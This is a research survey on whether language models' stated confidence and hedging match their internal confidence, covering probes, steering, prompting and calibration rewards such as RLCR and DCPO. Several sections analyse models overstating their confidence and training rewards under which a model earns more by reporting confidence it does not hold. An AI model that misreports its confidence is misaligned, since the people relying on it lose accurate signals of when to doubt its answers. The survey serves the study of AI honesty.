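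### Knowledge, user preferences and better probes

Yona and colleagues reply to three objections. One is that work on hedging could draw effort away from making models more accurate. They answer that companies already have strong incentives to add knowledge to their models and should continue, especially in newer areas such as questions about images, where models can still improve a lot. They see hedging as a way to handle whatever the model still doesn't know.

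Another objection is that users prefer confident answers and may see constant hedging as incompetence. This preference may partly explain why models trained on human ratings are so decisive. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't cover creative work, and that a model can flag a single date or line of code in a long answer without qualifying the rest. That would make hedges less annoying, but it doesn't remove the commercial pressure to sound confident. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged one, training on their ratings will keep producing confident wrong answers to factual questions. Yona and colleagues accept that users' expectations will also have to change.

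Some researchers believe that models represent the truth internally and that better probes will find it. A model could then withhold its wrong answers and lose few right ones. Yona and colleagues doubt that any single representation of truth covers all obscure facts, and they note that confidence signals are already available. They add that reasoning models express their confidence better than other models even though they hallucinate more, which suggests that gauging confidence and getting facts right are different abilities.

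Better probes would still change which confidence level users should want to hear. Suppose a probe with a good record gives a chatbot's answer about a television station a 20% chance of being right, while the chatbot would repeat that answer nine times out of ten. A user deciding whether to rely on the answer would want to hear 20%, but faithful uncertainty, if measured by how often the chatbot repeats its answer, requires it to say 90%.

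## How closely do current models' statements follow their internal confidence?

On most measures, current models' statements don't follow their internal confidence very closely. When researchers ask a model to rate its confidence, it tends to give a high number regardless of its internal confidence, and when it answers in its own words, it mostly doesn't hedge. How serious the mismatch looks depends on which internal measure the researchers use and what score a model could get without using its internal state.

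### Ratings on single questions

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared stated and internal confidence in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of their ten tasks had a fixed set of possible answers. On these, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers divided the rating by 10 and compared the result with the probability the model had assigned to that answer.

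On single questions, the correlation between models' internal confidence and their stated confidence ratings averaged 0.135, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation. Internal confidence therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the ratings (0.135² ≈ 0.018). The correlation rose to 0.48 when the researchers first averaged both kinds of confidence over all the questions in each combination of task, model and prompt. Because this higher figure describes averages, it is little help to a user deciding which of two answers to doubt.

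Much of the 0.48 correlation comes from the difference between base models, which have only learned to continue text, and instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, as chatbots do. The instruction-tuned models had higher ratings and higher internal probabilities. The correlation between the averages was 0.26 among base models alone and about zero among instruction-tuned models. The two types compared as follows on single questions.

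| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rating and internal confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between rating and internal confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error of the ratings | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation could be due to chance. Instruction-tuned models had 1.5 times the calibration error of base models, but the gap between their ratings and their internal confidence was only about an eighth larger. Since their internal probabilities were often close to 1, much of their extra overconfidence is probably in the internal signal as well as in the ratings. The increase in calibration error should therefore not be read entirely as a loss of honesty.

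A weak correlation can also make a model look less honest than it is. If a model's internal confidence is between 0.95 and 1 on every question and it always rates its confidence 9 or 10 out of 10, the correlation may be zero even though no rating is off by more than 0.1. A model that always overstates its internal confidence by 0.3 has a correlation of 1. Zhang and colleagues found that more widely spread ratings correlated better with internal confidence but were also further from it. They call stated confidence a "lossy channel" because a model that gives the same rating in many different internal states loses the distinctions between them.

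A model's ratings of its own answers can carry some information about which answers are right. A small test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano sampled 16 answers to each question and took a vote. A simple majority was right 73% of the time, and weighting each vote by the model's own rating raised this to 78%.

Confidence ratings that barely vary are a bigger problem when the question is medical. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient described symptoms. The models listed their five most likely diagnoses and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. They rated almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5 regardless of their internal certainty, which the researchers measured from token probabilities in six of the open models. A patient therefore couldn't tell from the rating how certain the model was.

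Models also often dropped diagnoses they had rated 5 for confidence when the patient expressed mild doubt, without adding a symptom or naming another disease. The share of conversations in which this happened ranged from 27% for MedGemma-27B to 94% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the patient only asked neutral follow-up questions, seven of the nine models dropped such diagnoses in at most 11.4% of conversations. These reversals don't prove that the rating overstated the model's confidence, since a model may defer to the patient while its internal confidence stays the same. Every model dropped diagnoses rated 5 less often than those with lower ratings, so the ratings did partly indicate whether a model would keep its diagnosis.

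### What is a faithfulness score of 0.6 worth?

Chatbots more often express confidence in words than in numbers. *MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten question sets, using a score proposed by Yona, Aharoni and Geva that compares how decisively a model states an answer with how consistent its sampled answers are. With no instruction about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they often made flat assertions even when their samples disagreed. Using the best of several simple prompts for each model and question set raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

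Hedging by the same amount every time can earn up to 0.75 on this score, and hedging at random earns more than the 0.5 that the paper assumes for it. Suppose a model's internal confidence *v* is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which the score's equal weighting of buckets roughly simulates. If the model chose its decisiveness evenly at random from the same range, independently of *v*, the two would differ by a third on average, and it would score 0.67. Other simple reporting strategies would score as follows.

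| Reporter | Decisiveness | Score | Does the wording follow internal confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 1 | 0.50 | No |
| Chooses by lot | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | No |
| Always says "maybe" | 0.5 | 0.75 | No |
| Hedges in the right order but never sounds less than 50% sure | 0.5 + *v*/2 | 0.75 | Yes |

All 16 averages with the best simple prompts are therefore below what random hedging would score. The main reason is that the models sound too sure, which even random hedging would partly correct. A higher score also doesn't prove that the wording follows internal confidence, because the last two reporters in the table get the same score.

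*MetaFaith* also tested whether models were more decisive on sets of questions where their internal confidence was higher. Only two of the 16 models showed a statistically clear relation. The test compared averages for each set, so it can't show whether, within a set, a model hedged the answers it was less confident in.

The scores also depend on the language model that judges decisiveness. In a test on 300 short answers, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of the same hedging phrases. Ratings made with the scoring instructions from the 2024 paper that introduced the score had a correlation of only 0.21. Small differences between studies that used different judges may therefore mean very little.

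### Could a model have its own meaning for "probably"?

A low score might only show that a model uses hedging words differently from people. If a model said "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was about 0.9, users could learn what it meant by the word. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested whether models are consistent in this way in May 2026, using 11 sets of questions and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

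For each phrase, the researchers averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences where it used that phrase. If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences with internal confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the phrase would mean 0.8 for that model on that task. The researchers then used these averages to predict the model's internal confidence in new sentences.

When the meanings and the new sentences came from the same task, the predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When they came from different tasks, the average error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who had learned how much confidence "probably" reflects in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question would often be misled on another. The same phrase tended to go with higher internal confidence on tasks where the model was more accurate.

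Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases had nearly identical meanings. Within a task, their standard deviation was only 8% of their average, or about 0.06 if the average were 0.8. This similarity makes the internal confidence behind a phrase easy to predict, but it also means users learn little from which phrase the model chooses.

Most models appeared to rank their phrases in a similar order across tasks, largely because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Without that category, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it didn't fall for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, then, whether they hedge is more informative than which hedge they choose.

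### Reasoning models

Reasoning models have more opportunities to express doubt because they write out their steps. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (ICML, a machine-learning conference, 2026) compared decisiveness with internal confidence at each step. It covered seven models and five sets of questions, from competition mathematics to legal reasoning.

The researchers measured internal confidence in three ways. The first used only token probabilities. The second combined those probabilities with the model's activations and carried confidence over from earlier steps. For the third, they had the model write the same step ten more times from the same starting point and counted how many versions agreed with the original.

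The two models in the main results scored between 0.65 and 0.79, but these scores aren't comparable with *MetaFaith*'s because the reasoning study averages only over the range of internal confidence that a model uses, which makes a high score easier to get. For example, a model whose internal confidence always lay between 0.6 and 0.9 would score about 0.93 if its wording had a constant decisiveness of 0.75.

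The token measure also has a scale problem. The researchers average the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, divide by 8, which they chose to suit the values they observed, and cap the result at 1. A raw value of 6 becomes a confidence of 0.75, but dividing by 10 would have made it 0.6 and changed the gap between confidence and decisiveness.

Rank correlations depend much less on the scale. Across single steps, decisiveness had an average correlation of 0.45 with the token measure, 0.21 with the measure that includes activations, and 0.16 with agreement among rewritten steps. The token measure may have the highest correlation partly because it reflects the wording of the step as well as the model's confidence in what the step claims.

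To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two ordinary chatbot models with versions trained further on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The table shows their results on graduate-level questions, scored with the measure that includes activations.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
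| Llama 3.1 8B after reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The trained models sounded far more hesitant, but their internal confidence rose slightly. They had apparently picked up a habit of questioning and correcting themselves in writing. By this measure, they understate their confidence. However, a phrase such as "wait, is that right?" in the middle of a calculation may start a check rather than report doubt.

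On a set of very hard expert questions, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-8B expressed about as much confidence as it had internally, but most of its answers were wrong. Its decisiveness averaged 0.68 and its internal confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the measure, but only 6% of its final answers were right. The comparison with accuracy is rough, because the confidence figures describe individual steps and a chain of mostly sound steps can still end in a wrong answer.

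### Separate directions inside the model

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the cause of overconfident ratings in the activations of three small open models. They use "faithfulness" to mean a match between stated confidence and an internal signal of accuracy, so their standard is closer to matching the facts than to matching the model's own beliefs.

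Researchers had each model answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of right answers. They trained one probe to predict that share from the model's activations, and another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its chances of answering correctly. Each probe gives every activation a weight, and these weights define a direction in activation space. On new questions for Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in the share of right answers, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

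To compare the directions *a* and *b*, Miao and Ungar calculated their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to rate itself well but doesn't use it when producing the rating.

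Right angles alone don't prove this, because the outputs of two such probes can still be correlated if the activations they read vary together. With *Σ* for the covariance of the activations, the correlation between the outputs is

$$\frac{a^{\top} \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{(a^{\top} \Sigma\, a)(b^{\top} \Sigma\, b)}}$$

which can be large even when *a* · *b* = 0. Miao and Ungar did compare sets of ten directions for each quantity, and found them about as far apart as random ones. But the accuracy probe, like any truth-trained probe, may pick up signs of error that play no part in the model's beliefs. The result is good evidence that models' ratings waste useful information, and weaker evidence that the models misreport what they believe.

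In a further experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Miao and Ungar compared two directions in the model's activations, one for stated confidence and one for accuracy. They found each by subtracting average activations at low values from those at high values. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the direction for higher stated confidence pointed partly towards lower accuracy. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign of confidence.

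The experiment doesn't quite show that reasoning is responsible. The combined prompt asked for the rating first and the solution second, and the researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request to do both tasks changed the relation. The change may also be limited to the model's stated rating, since Zhang and colleagues found that asking for a rating didn't change models' accuracy and had little effect on their answer probabilities.

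Experiments like these require access to a model's activations, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, often small ones. For closed models, researchers usually have to rely on agreement among a model's sampled answers. The medical study included two closed models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but measured internal certainty only in open ones.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

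Researchers have tried to close the gap by changing a model's instructions, its weights or its activations. Results from the first two approaches can be roughly compared, because both groups used PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, and started from models already asked to express uncertainty.

| Remedy | What it changes | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts about self-awareness | Instructions | 0.51–0.60 | 0.63–0.75 |
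| Fine-tuning on faithfully hedged answers | Weights | 0.55–0.59 | 0.71–0.79 |

*MetaFaith*'s most successful prompts tell the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and give it examples of hedging language. Without the part about self-awareness, the four models tested still scored 0.60 to 0.69, so the examples account for half or more of the improvement. Some of the gain may also come from hedging more often. Still, people preferred the responses to these prompts over the responses to a plain request to express uncertainty 83% of the time.

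The prompts don't work on every kind of model. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* found that similar prompts made reasoning models more accurate but barely changed their faithfulness. When Zhang and colleagues added criticism, approval or irrelevant text to their prompts, each addition raised the models' ratings and weakened the link between those ratings and internal confidence. Telling models to base their ratings on their internal probabilities didn't significantly help.

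Fine-tuning seems to teach more than a general habit of hedging. Eikema and colleagues also trained one model to output a number instead of a phrase, and it scored 0.81 on PopQA, compared with 0.78 when the same model hedged in words. No constant level of hedging could score that high if internal confidence were evenly spread. They tested only short factual questions, nearly all answered with a single claim, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a page of advice.

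The trained answers can also read oddly. The same model described 54% of its own PopQA answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." This is faithful if the model rarely gives that name, but someone who asked who directed the film would probably prefer "I don't know" or a list of candidates.

Steering changes the activations while the model is writing. Miao and Ungar used 11 differently worded prompts to get high and low ratings for the same question, then averaged the difference in activations between the two. Adding a multiple α of this difference *d* to the activations *h* gives

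$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

As the steering strength α went from −0.75 to 0.75, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems rose from 18% to 86%, compared with 45% without steering. This shows that the steering direction has a causal effect on stated confidence. Miao and Ungar then chose α separately for each question so that stated confidence would match the accuracy probe's prediction. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

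These are large improvements by the world-relative standard. But the steered rating is the probe's forecast, stated by the model. If the model's own credence differs, successful steering makes the report less honest. Researchers could instead steer towards agreement among samples, which would suit the belief-relative standard better.

### When calibration methods make wording less faithful

*MetaFaith* tested whether methods for improving calibration also improve faithfulness. The researchers applied three such methods to four models on four sets of questions, and always asked the models to express uncertainty. Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidences by a single factor, set using questions with known answers. Fact-and-Reflection has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before stating its confidence. Shifting Attention to Relevance estimates uncertainty from token probabilities,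 giving more weight to the words that matter most.

| Method | Faithfulness scores | Change in the 16 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51–0.62 | |
| Temperature scaling | 0.47–0.69 | Higher in 8, lower in 5, equal in 3 |
| Fact-and-Reflection | 0.17–0.29 | Lower in all 16 |
| Shifting Attention to Relevance | 0.10–0.17 | Lower in all 16 |

Some conflict between calibration and faithfulness is expected, because when a model keeps repeating a mistake, a calibrated statement has to be less confident than a faithful one. The size of the drops is more doubtful. If every answer contains one claim and all ten confidence buckets contain answers, the score can't fall below 0.2, however badly the model chooses its words. Yet all the scores for Shifting Attention to Relevance are below 0.2. Some buckets were probably empty, so the scores depend on how the researchers counted them. Shifting Attention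 to Relevance also estimates uncertainty without rewording anything, so part of the drop may reflect a change in the measured confidence rather than the language.

*MetaFaith* also tests, without using these methods, whether each model's wording was more faithful on the sets of questions where its internal confidence was better calibrated. For most models there was little relation between the two. For the four versions of Tülu 3, an open model, wording tended to match internal confidence better where that confidence was less reliable, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.58 between faithfulness and calibration error.

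## Does rewarding calibrated confidence teach a model to report what it believes?

Developers can reward a model during training for stating confidence that fits the facts. This makes the model better calibrated, especially on questions like those it trained on. But the reward depends only on what the model says and whether its answer is right, not on what the model believes, so a model can earn it whether or not it becomes more honest.

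### A reward for calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for each answer and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Reasoning models usually get 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer. Mehul Damani, an MIT researcher, explains in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that a model trained this way "naturally learns to guess when it is unsure".

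Rewarding only correctness can also make a model more confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B this way. Its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence increased. To earn the full reward on a training question, a model must answer correctly every time, so its sampled answers all agree. Ma and colleagues argue that this certainty carries over to similar new questions, where the answer may be wrong.

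Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a remedy called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence *s*. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (s - y)^2$$

A right answer scores 0.99 if the model reports 90% confidence and 0.51 if it reports 30%. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% and −0.09 at 30%.

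If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *p*, its expected reward is *p*², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% avoids any penalty but earns 0. Some other penalties can make the deliberately wrong answer the better choice. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 the model would get for a deliberately wrong answer at 0%.

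Damani and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model both paragraphs, one of them or neither, along with irrelevant ones. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA: share right | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: share right | Other sets: calibration error | Other sets: AUROC |
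|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR did more than lower confidence across the board, since the model's AUROC also rose. But on HotpotQA, anyone reading the prompt can see when a paragraph is missing. The model could have learned to report lower confidence in those cases without using any belief about its answer.

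### Three ways to earn the reward

A model whose credences are accurate can earn the calibration reward by reporting them. If it is 90% sure of one answer and 30% sure of another, it only has to learn to state those numbers.

A model can also learn its track record. If it gets 30% of television questions right in training, it can report 30% confidence on every television question, however sure it is of the particular answer.

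The model can also revise its credence. After many wrong answers about television, it may become less sure of such answers and report its new credence honestly. The model's statement still matches its belief when it reads out or revises its credence, but may not when it learns a track record.

The squared-error penalty shows when the reward favours honesty. If a share *a* of the answers given with confidence *s* are right, the average penalty is

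$$a(1-s)^2 + (1-a)s^2 = a(1-a) + (s-a)^2$$

This formula doesn't include the credence. The table applies the formula to two of the earlier reporters, each with 60 right answers out of 100.

| Credences | Report | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on half and 0.3 on half, both accurate | Honest | 0.15 |
| 0.9 on half and 0.3 on half, both accurate | 0.6 on all | 0.24 |
| 0.9 on all, with 60% right | Honest | 0.33 |
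| 0.9 on all, with 60% right | 0.6 on all | 0.24 |

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of its answers. If 90% of them are correct, honestly reporting 90% gives an average penalty 0.09 lower than saying 60% every time. If the model is overconfident and only 60% are correct, the honest report gives a penalty 0.09 higher. The model then earns more reward by saying 60%, and it earns the same reward whether it has lowered its credence to 0.6 or still believes 0.9.

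Training a model with a squared-error rule can teach it to stop stating a mistaken belief, because actual outcomes determine which statements it learns to repeat. If 40% of its answers are wrong, saying "60%" scores better on average than saying "90%", so it learns to say "60%" even if it believes "90%". A person paid by the same rule would still do best, by her own estimate, to state her mistaken credence, because she uses that credence to work out what to say.

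Developers can also influence whether a model's answers change along with its stated confidence. Ma and colleagues found that when a model is overconfident, the changes that improve its accuracy partly conflict with those that improve its calibration. Their method, DCPO, therefore rewards the words of the answer separately from the words that state confidence. On five sets of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 4.3% higher than RLCR's, and its calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model. Separating the rewards may make it easier for training to correct the model's stated confidence without changing the beliefs behind its answers, although both still depend on the same weights.

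### Why the numbers stay bunched together

A model can learn only from the confidence levels it tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the models mostly gave a few high values even when they were wrong. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its calibration error but didn't raise its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model had corrected its average confidence by shifting between a few high numbers.

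Their explanation is that training pushes the model towards a confidence level in proportion to how often the model already states it. If *π<sub>s</sub>* is the probability of stating *s*, *u<sub>s</sub>* the expected reward for it, and *ū* the average reward over all the levels the model might state, then

$$\text{push towards } s = \pi_s\,(u_s - \bar{u})$$

Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly 60% of the time, but states 90% confidence 99 times in 100 and 60% confidence once. Under the penalties above, the push towards stating 60% is about 0.01 × 0.089 = 0.0009. If the model stated the two confidence levels equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.045 = 0.0225, or 25 times as strong.

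Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, counted how many confidence levels models effectively use. If the model states level *v* in a share *p<sub>v</sub>* of its answers, the effective number of levels is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_v p_v^2}$$

A model that says 95% in 80 of 100 answers and 90% in the other 20 effectively uses about 1.5 confidence levels. The models Fan and colleagues studied effectively used fewer than ten, both before and after training, including training with RLCR and DCPO. Damani and colleagues showed that RLCR can improve discrimination, but they started from a model that had learned only to continue text, and trained it on different questions.

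Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model on examples of many confidence levels to widen the range it uses before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and calculate the share that were right. The target confidence is halfway between that share and 1 for a right answer, or halfway between that share and 0 for a wrong one. If 60% were right, the targets are 0.8 and 0.3. The fine-tuning improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

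Fan and colleagues instead reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. They calculate the model's confidence by dividing the probability of the high-confidence token by the sum of both tokens' probabilities, which gives values across the full range from 0 to 1. But both methods set their targets with an answer key, so they make the confidence more informative about the facts without requiring it to match the model's credence.

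### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) examined what models learn when trained to predict whether they will be right. The researchers used ten mostly small open models and five sets of multiple-choice questions: two on science and other academic subjects, two on arithmetic, and one on medicine. They kept some whole topics, such as philosophy, ophthalmology and multiplication by a single digit, out of training for use in the test.

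From the probabilities that a model gave to the options, they calculated two quantities for each question. Accuracy was the probability of the right option. Output consistency measured how strongly the probabilities were concentrated on one option, right or wrong. With *M* options and entropy *H*, it was

$$\text{output consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its output consistency is 0.88. We can use confidently wrong answers like this to tell whether a model has learned to track accuracy or output consistency.

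The researchers added a small set of trainable weights and a probe to each model, and trained them to predict the model's accuracy before it answered. On the held-out topics, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73. Before training, the percentages the models stated in text had a correlation of 0.04 with actual accuracy. Part of this difference could come from the change in method, because the researchers read the trained confidence from the probe instead of from text. The result shows that training can make a model's activations predict its accuracy much better than its earlier stated percentages did, but it doesn't show that the models learned to state the probe's estimates in text.

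For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence behaved differently on medicine and arithmetic.

| Trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, the probe gave high confidence when the model reliably chose the right option, but often also when it reliably chose a wrong one. The probe never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, although the model did worse than that on many questions. On arithmetic, though, the probe learned to recognise the model's confident mistakes.

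Yax and colleagues trace the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. Multiplication by a single digit resembles the harder multiplications and easy additions used in training, whereas ophthalmology is a separate subject from, say, pharmacology. To check this, they tested every trained model on all five sets. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but tracked output consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, trained confidence tended to be closer to output consistency when a question was less similar to the training data.

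Models also learned to track output consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they learned their accuracy on individual training questions only later, and this didn't extend to the held-out topics.

The probe may simply have picked up the answer probabilities, which the model calculates from its final activations. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. The probe still tracked output consistency, but its special ability to track accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

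Yax and colleagues call output-consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition because the model uses its own internal state. They call accuracy tracking "third-person" because an outside observer could learn the same thing from the model's results. The first corresponds to reading out a credence, and the second to learning a track record. The experiment suggests that one training method can produce both, and that the model relies mainly on its track record for familiar questions and on the internal signal for unfamiliar ones.

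Consistency only partly matches credence, since a model could give the same answer every time for reasons other than belief. The probe may also be predicting accuracy from consistency, since competent models are usually right when they are consistent. The experiment couldn't show whether training revises beliefs, because the researchers calculated accuracy from the original model's answers and the trained version could no longer answer questions.

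### Does training expose a signal or build one?

Ni and colleagues' method, EliCal, first trains the model to predict an internal signal, which is how often 20 sampled answers would agree with its main answer. This stage requires no answer key. The second stage corrects the signal by training the model on a small number of questions with graded answers to predict how often it is right. Like Yax and colleagues, they read the result from an added output rather than from the model's text. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average AUROC was as follows:

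| Source of confidence | Five familiar question sets | Five new question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| First stage only | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Training only on 1,000 graded questions | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Both stages, 1,000 graded questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Both stages, over 560,000 graded questions | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The first stage predicts correctness almost as well as sampling 20 answers, so the activations evidently contain much of the same information before the model answers. This stage trains the model for faithfulness, and the second trains it for accuracy instead.

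On 2WikiMultihopQA, one of the familiar sets, the second stage must have used something besides agreement among samples. That agreement had an AUROC of only 0.55, and the first stage reached 0.54, but adding 1,000 graded questions raised the AUROC to 0.82. The model may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, or found other internal signs of error. The final number is much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it no longer reflects only how consistently the model would answer.

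The first stage also helped with questions in a new format. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, EliCal did better than training on graded answers alone, even when that training used more than 560,000 graded answers. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that output consistency transfers more easily than a track record.

EliCal keeps the model's original weights fixed, so it doesn't alter the answers. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state its confidence in text, which could have changed its answers as well as its confidence. The reward was 2*s* − *s*² for a right answer and −*s*² for a wrong one, where *s* is the stated confidence. This is equivalent to the RLCR reward. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while the share of right answers barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

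Guo and colleagues then examined the model's activations at the point where it writes its confidence number. Before training, these corresponded to high numbers for both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, many wrong answers led to low numbers, but the representations otherwise kept much the same structure. They conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal that was already there. The similar structure is good evidence against a wholly new mechanism, but the old signal could be a sign of likely error rather than a belief.

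In a second experiment, they trained the model to write a marker meaning "uncertain" in the middle of its reasoning whenever that reasoning seemed unreliable. This changed the model's later layers more extensively. A right answer earned 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If *p* is the chance of being right and the marker doesn't affect the answer, using it pays when

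$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

If training rewards calibrated confidence, a model that is right only half the time on a topic gets more reward by marking its answers as uncertain, even if it is sure of them.

Separate evidence points to an internal state that training could expose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that activations in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, taken just before it answered a question, predicted both its stated confidence and a calibrated measure of its confidence. Neither measure added much to what the activations already contained. The activations were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59, which makes them a better candidate for the model's credence than a signal chosen because it predicts the truth.

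### Telling the three routes apart

A low calibration error can't show how a model earned its reward, but other tests can. The table lists the results to expect if a model relies entirely on one route, though a real model may combine several.

| Test | Reads out its credence | Has learned its track record | Has revised its credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a new topic | Statement follows internal confidence | Statement follows the most similar familiar topic | Statement follows internal confidence |
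| Repeat a question it used to get confidently wrong | Statement and bets both stay confident | Statement becomes doubtful, bets stay confident | Statement and bets both become doubtful |
| Train another model on the same record of right and wrong answers | Other model predicts the confidence less well | Other model does about as well | Other model predicts the confidence less well |
| Lower its credence by editing its activations | Stated confidence falls | Stated confidence stays the same | Stated confidence falls |

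The RLCR model's AUROC of 0.68 on question sets it hadn't trained on suggests that it learned more than a list of its strengths and weaknesses. But it could have learned some general sign of difficulty, such as hesitant reasoning, that other readers could use too.

Damani and colleagues also found that after RLCR, a model's stated confidence varied less between different lines of reasoning that reached the same answer. This could happen because the model has a stable degree of belief in the answer. It could also happen because the model has learned to report its average accuracy on the topic, which would be the same for every line of reasoning.

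Confidently wrong answers are more revealing because they can help show whether a model has learned its track record or revised its belief. Its statement would change in the same way in both cases, so researchers would have to measure its bets or other choices before and after training. Yax and colleagues' probe detected confident mistakes in arithmetic, but the study included no such choices.

To test whether a model has information about itself that outsiders lack, researchers can compare how well it and another model predict whether its answers are right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two larger open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to make these predictions about their own and each other's answers. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. This shows that predicting a model's errors doesn't require special access to that model, but Qwen may have done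 better because it knew more of the answers.

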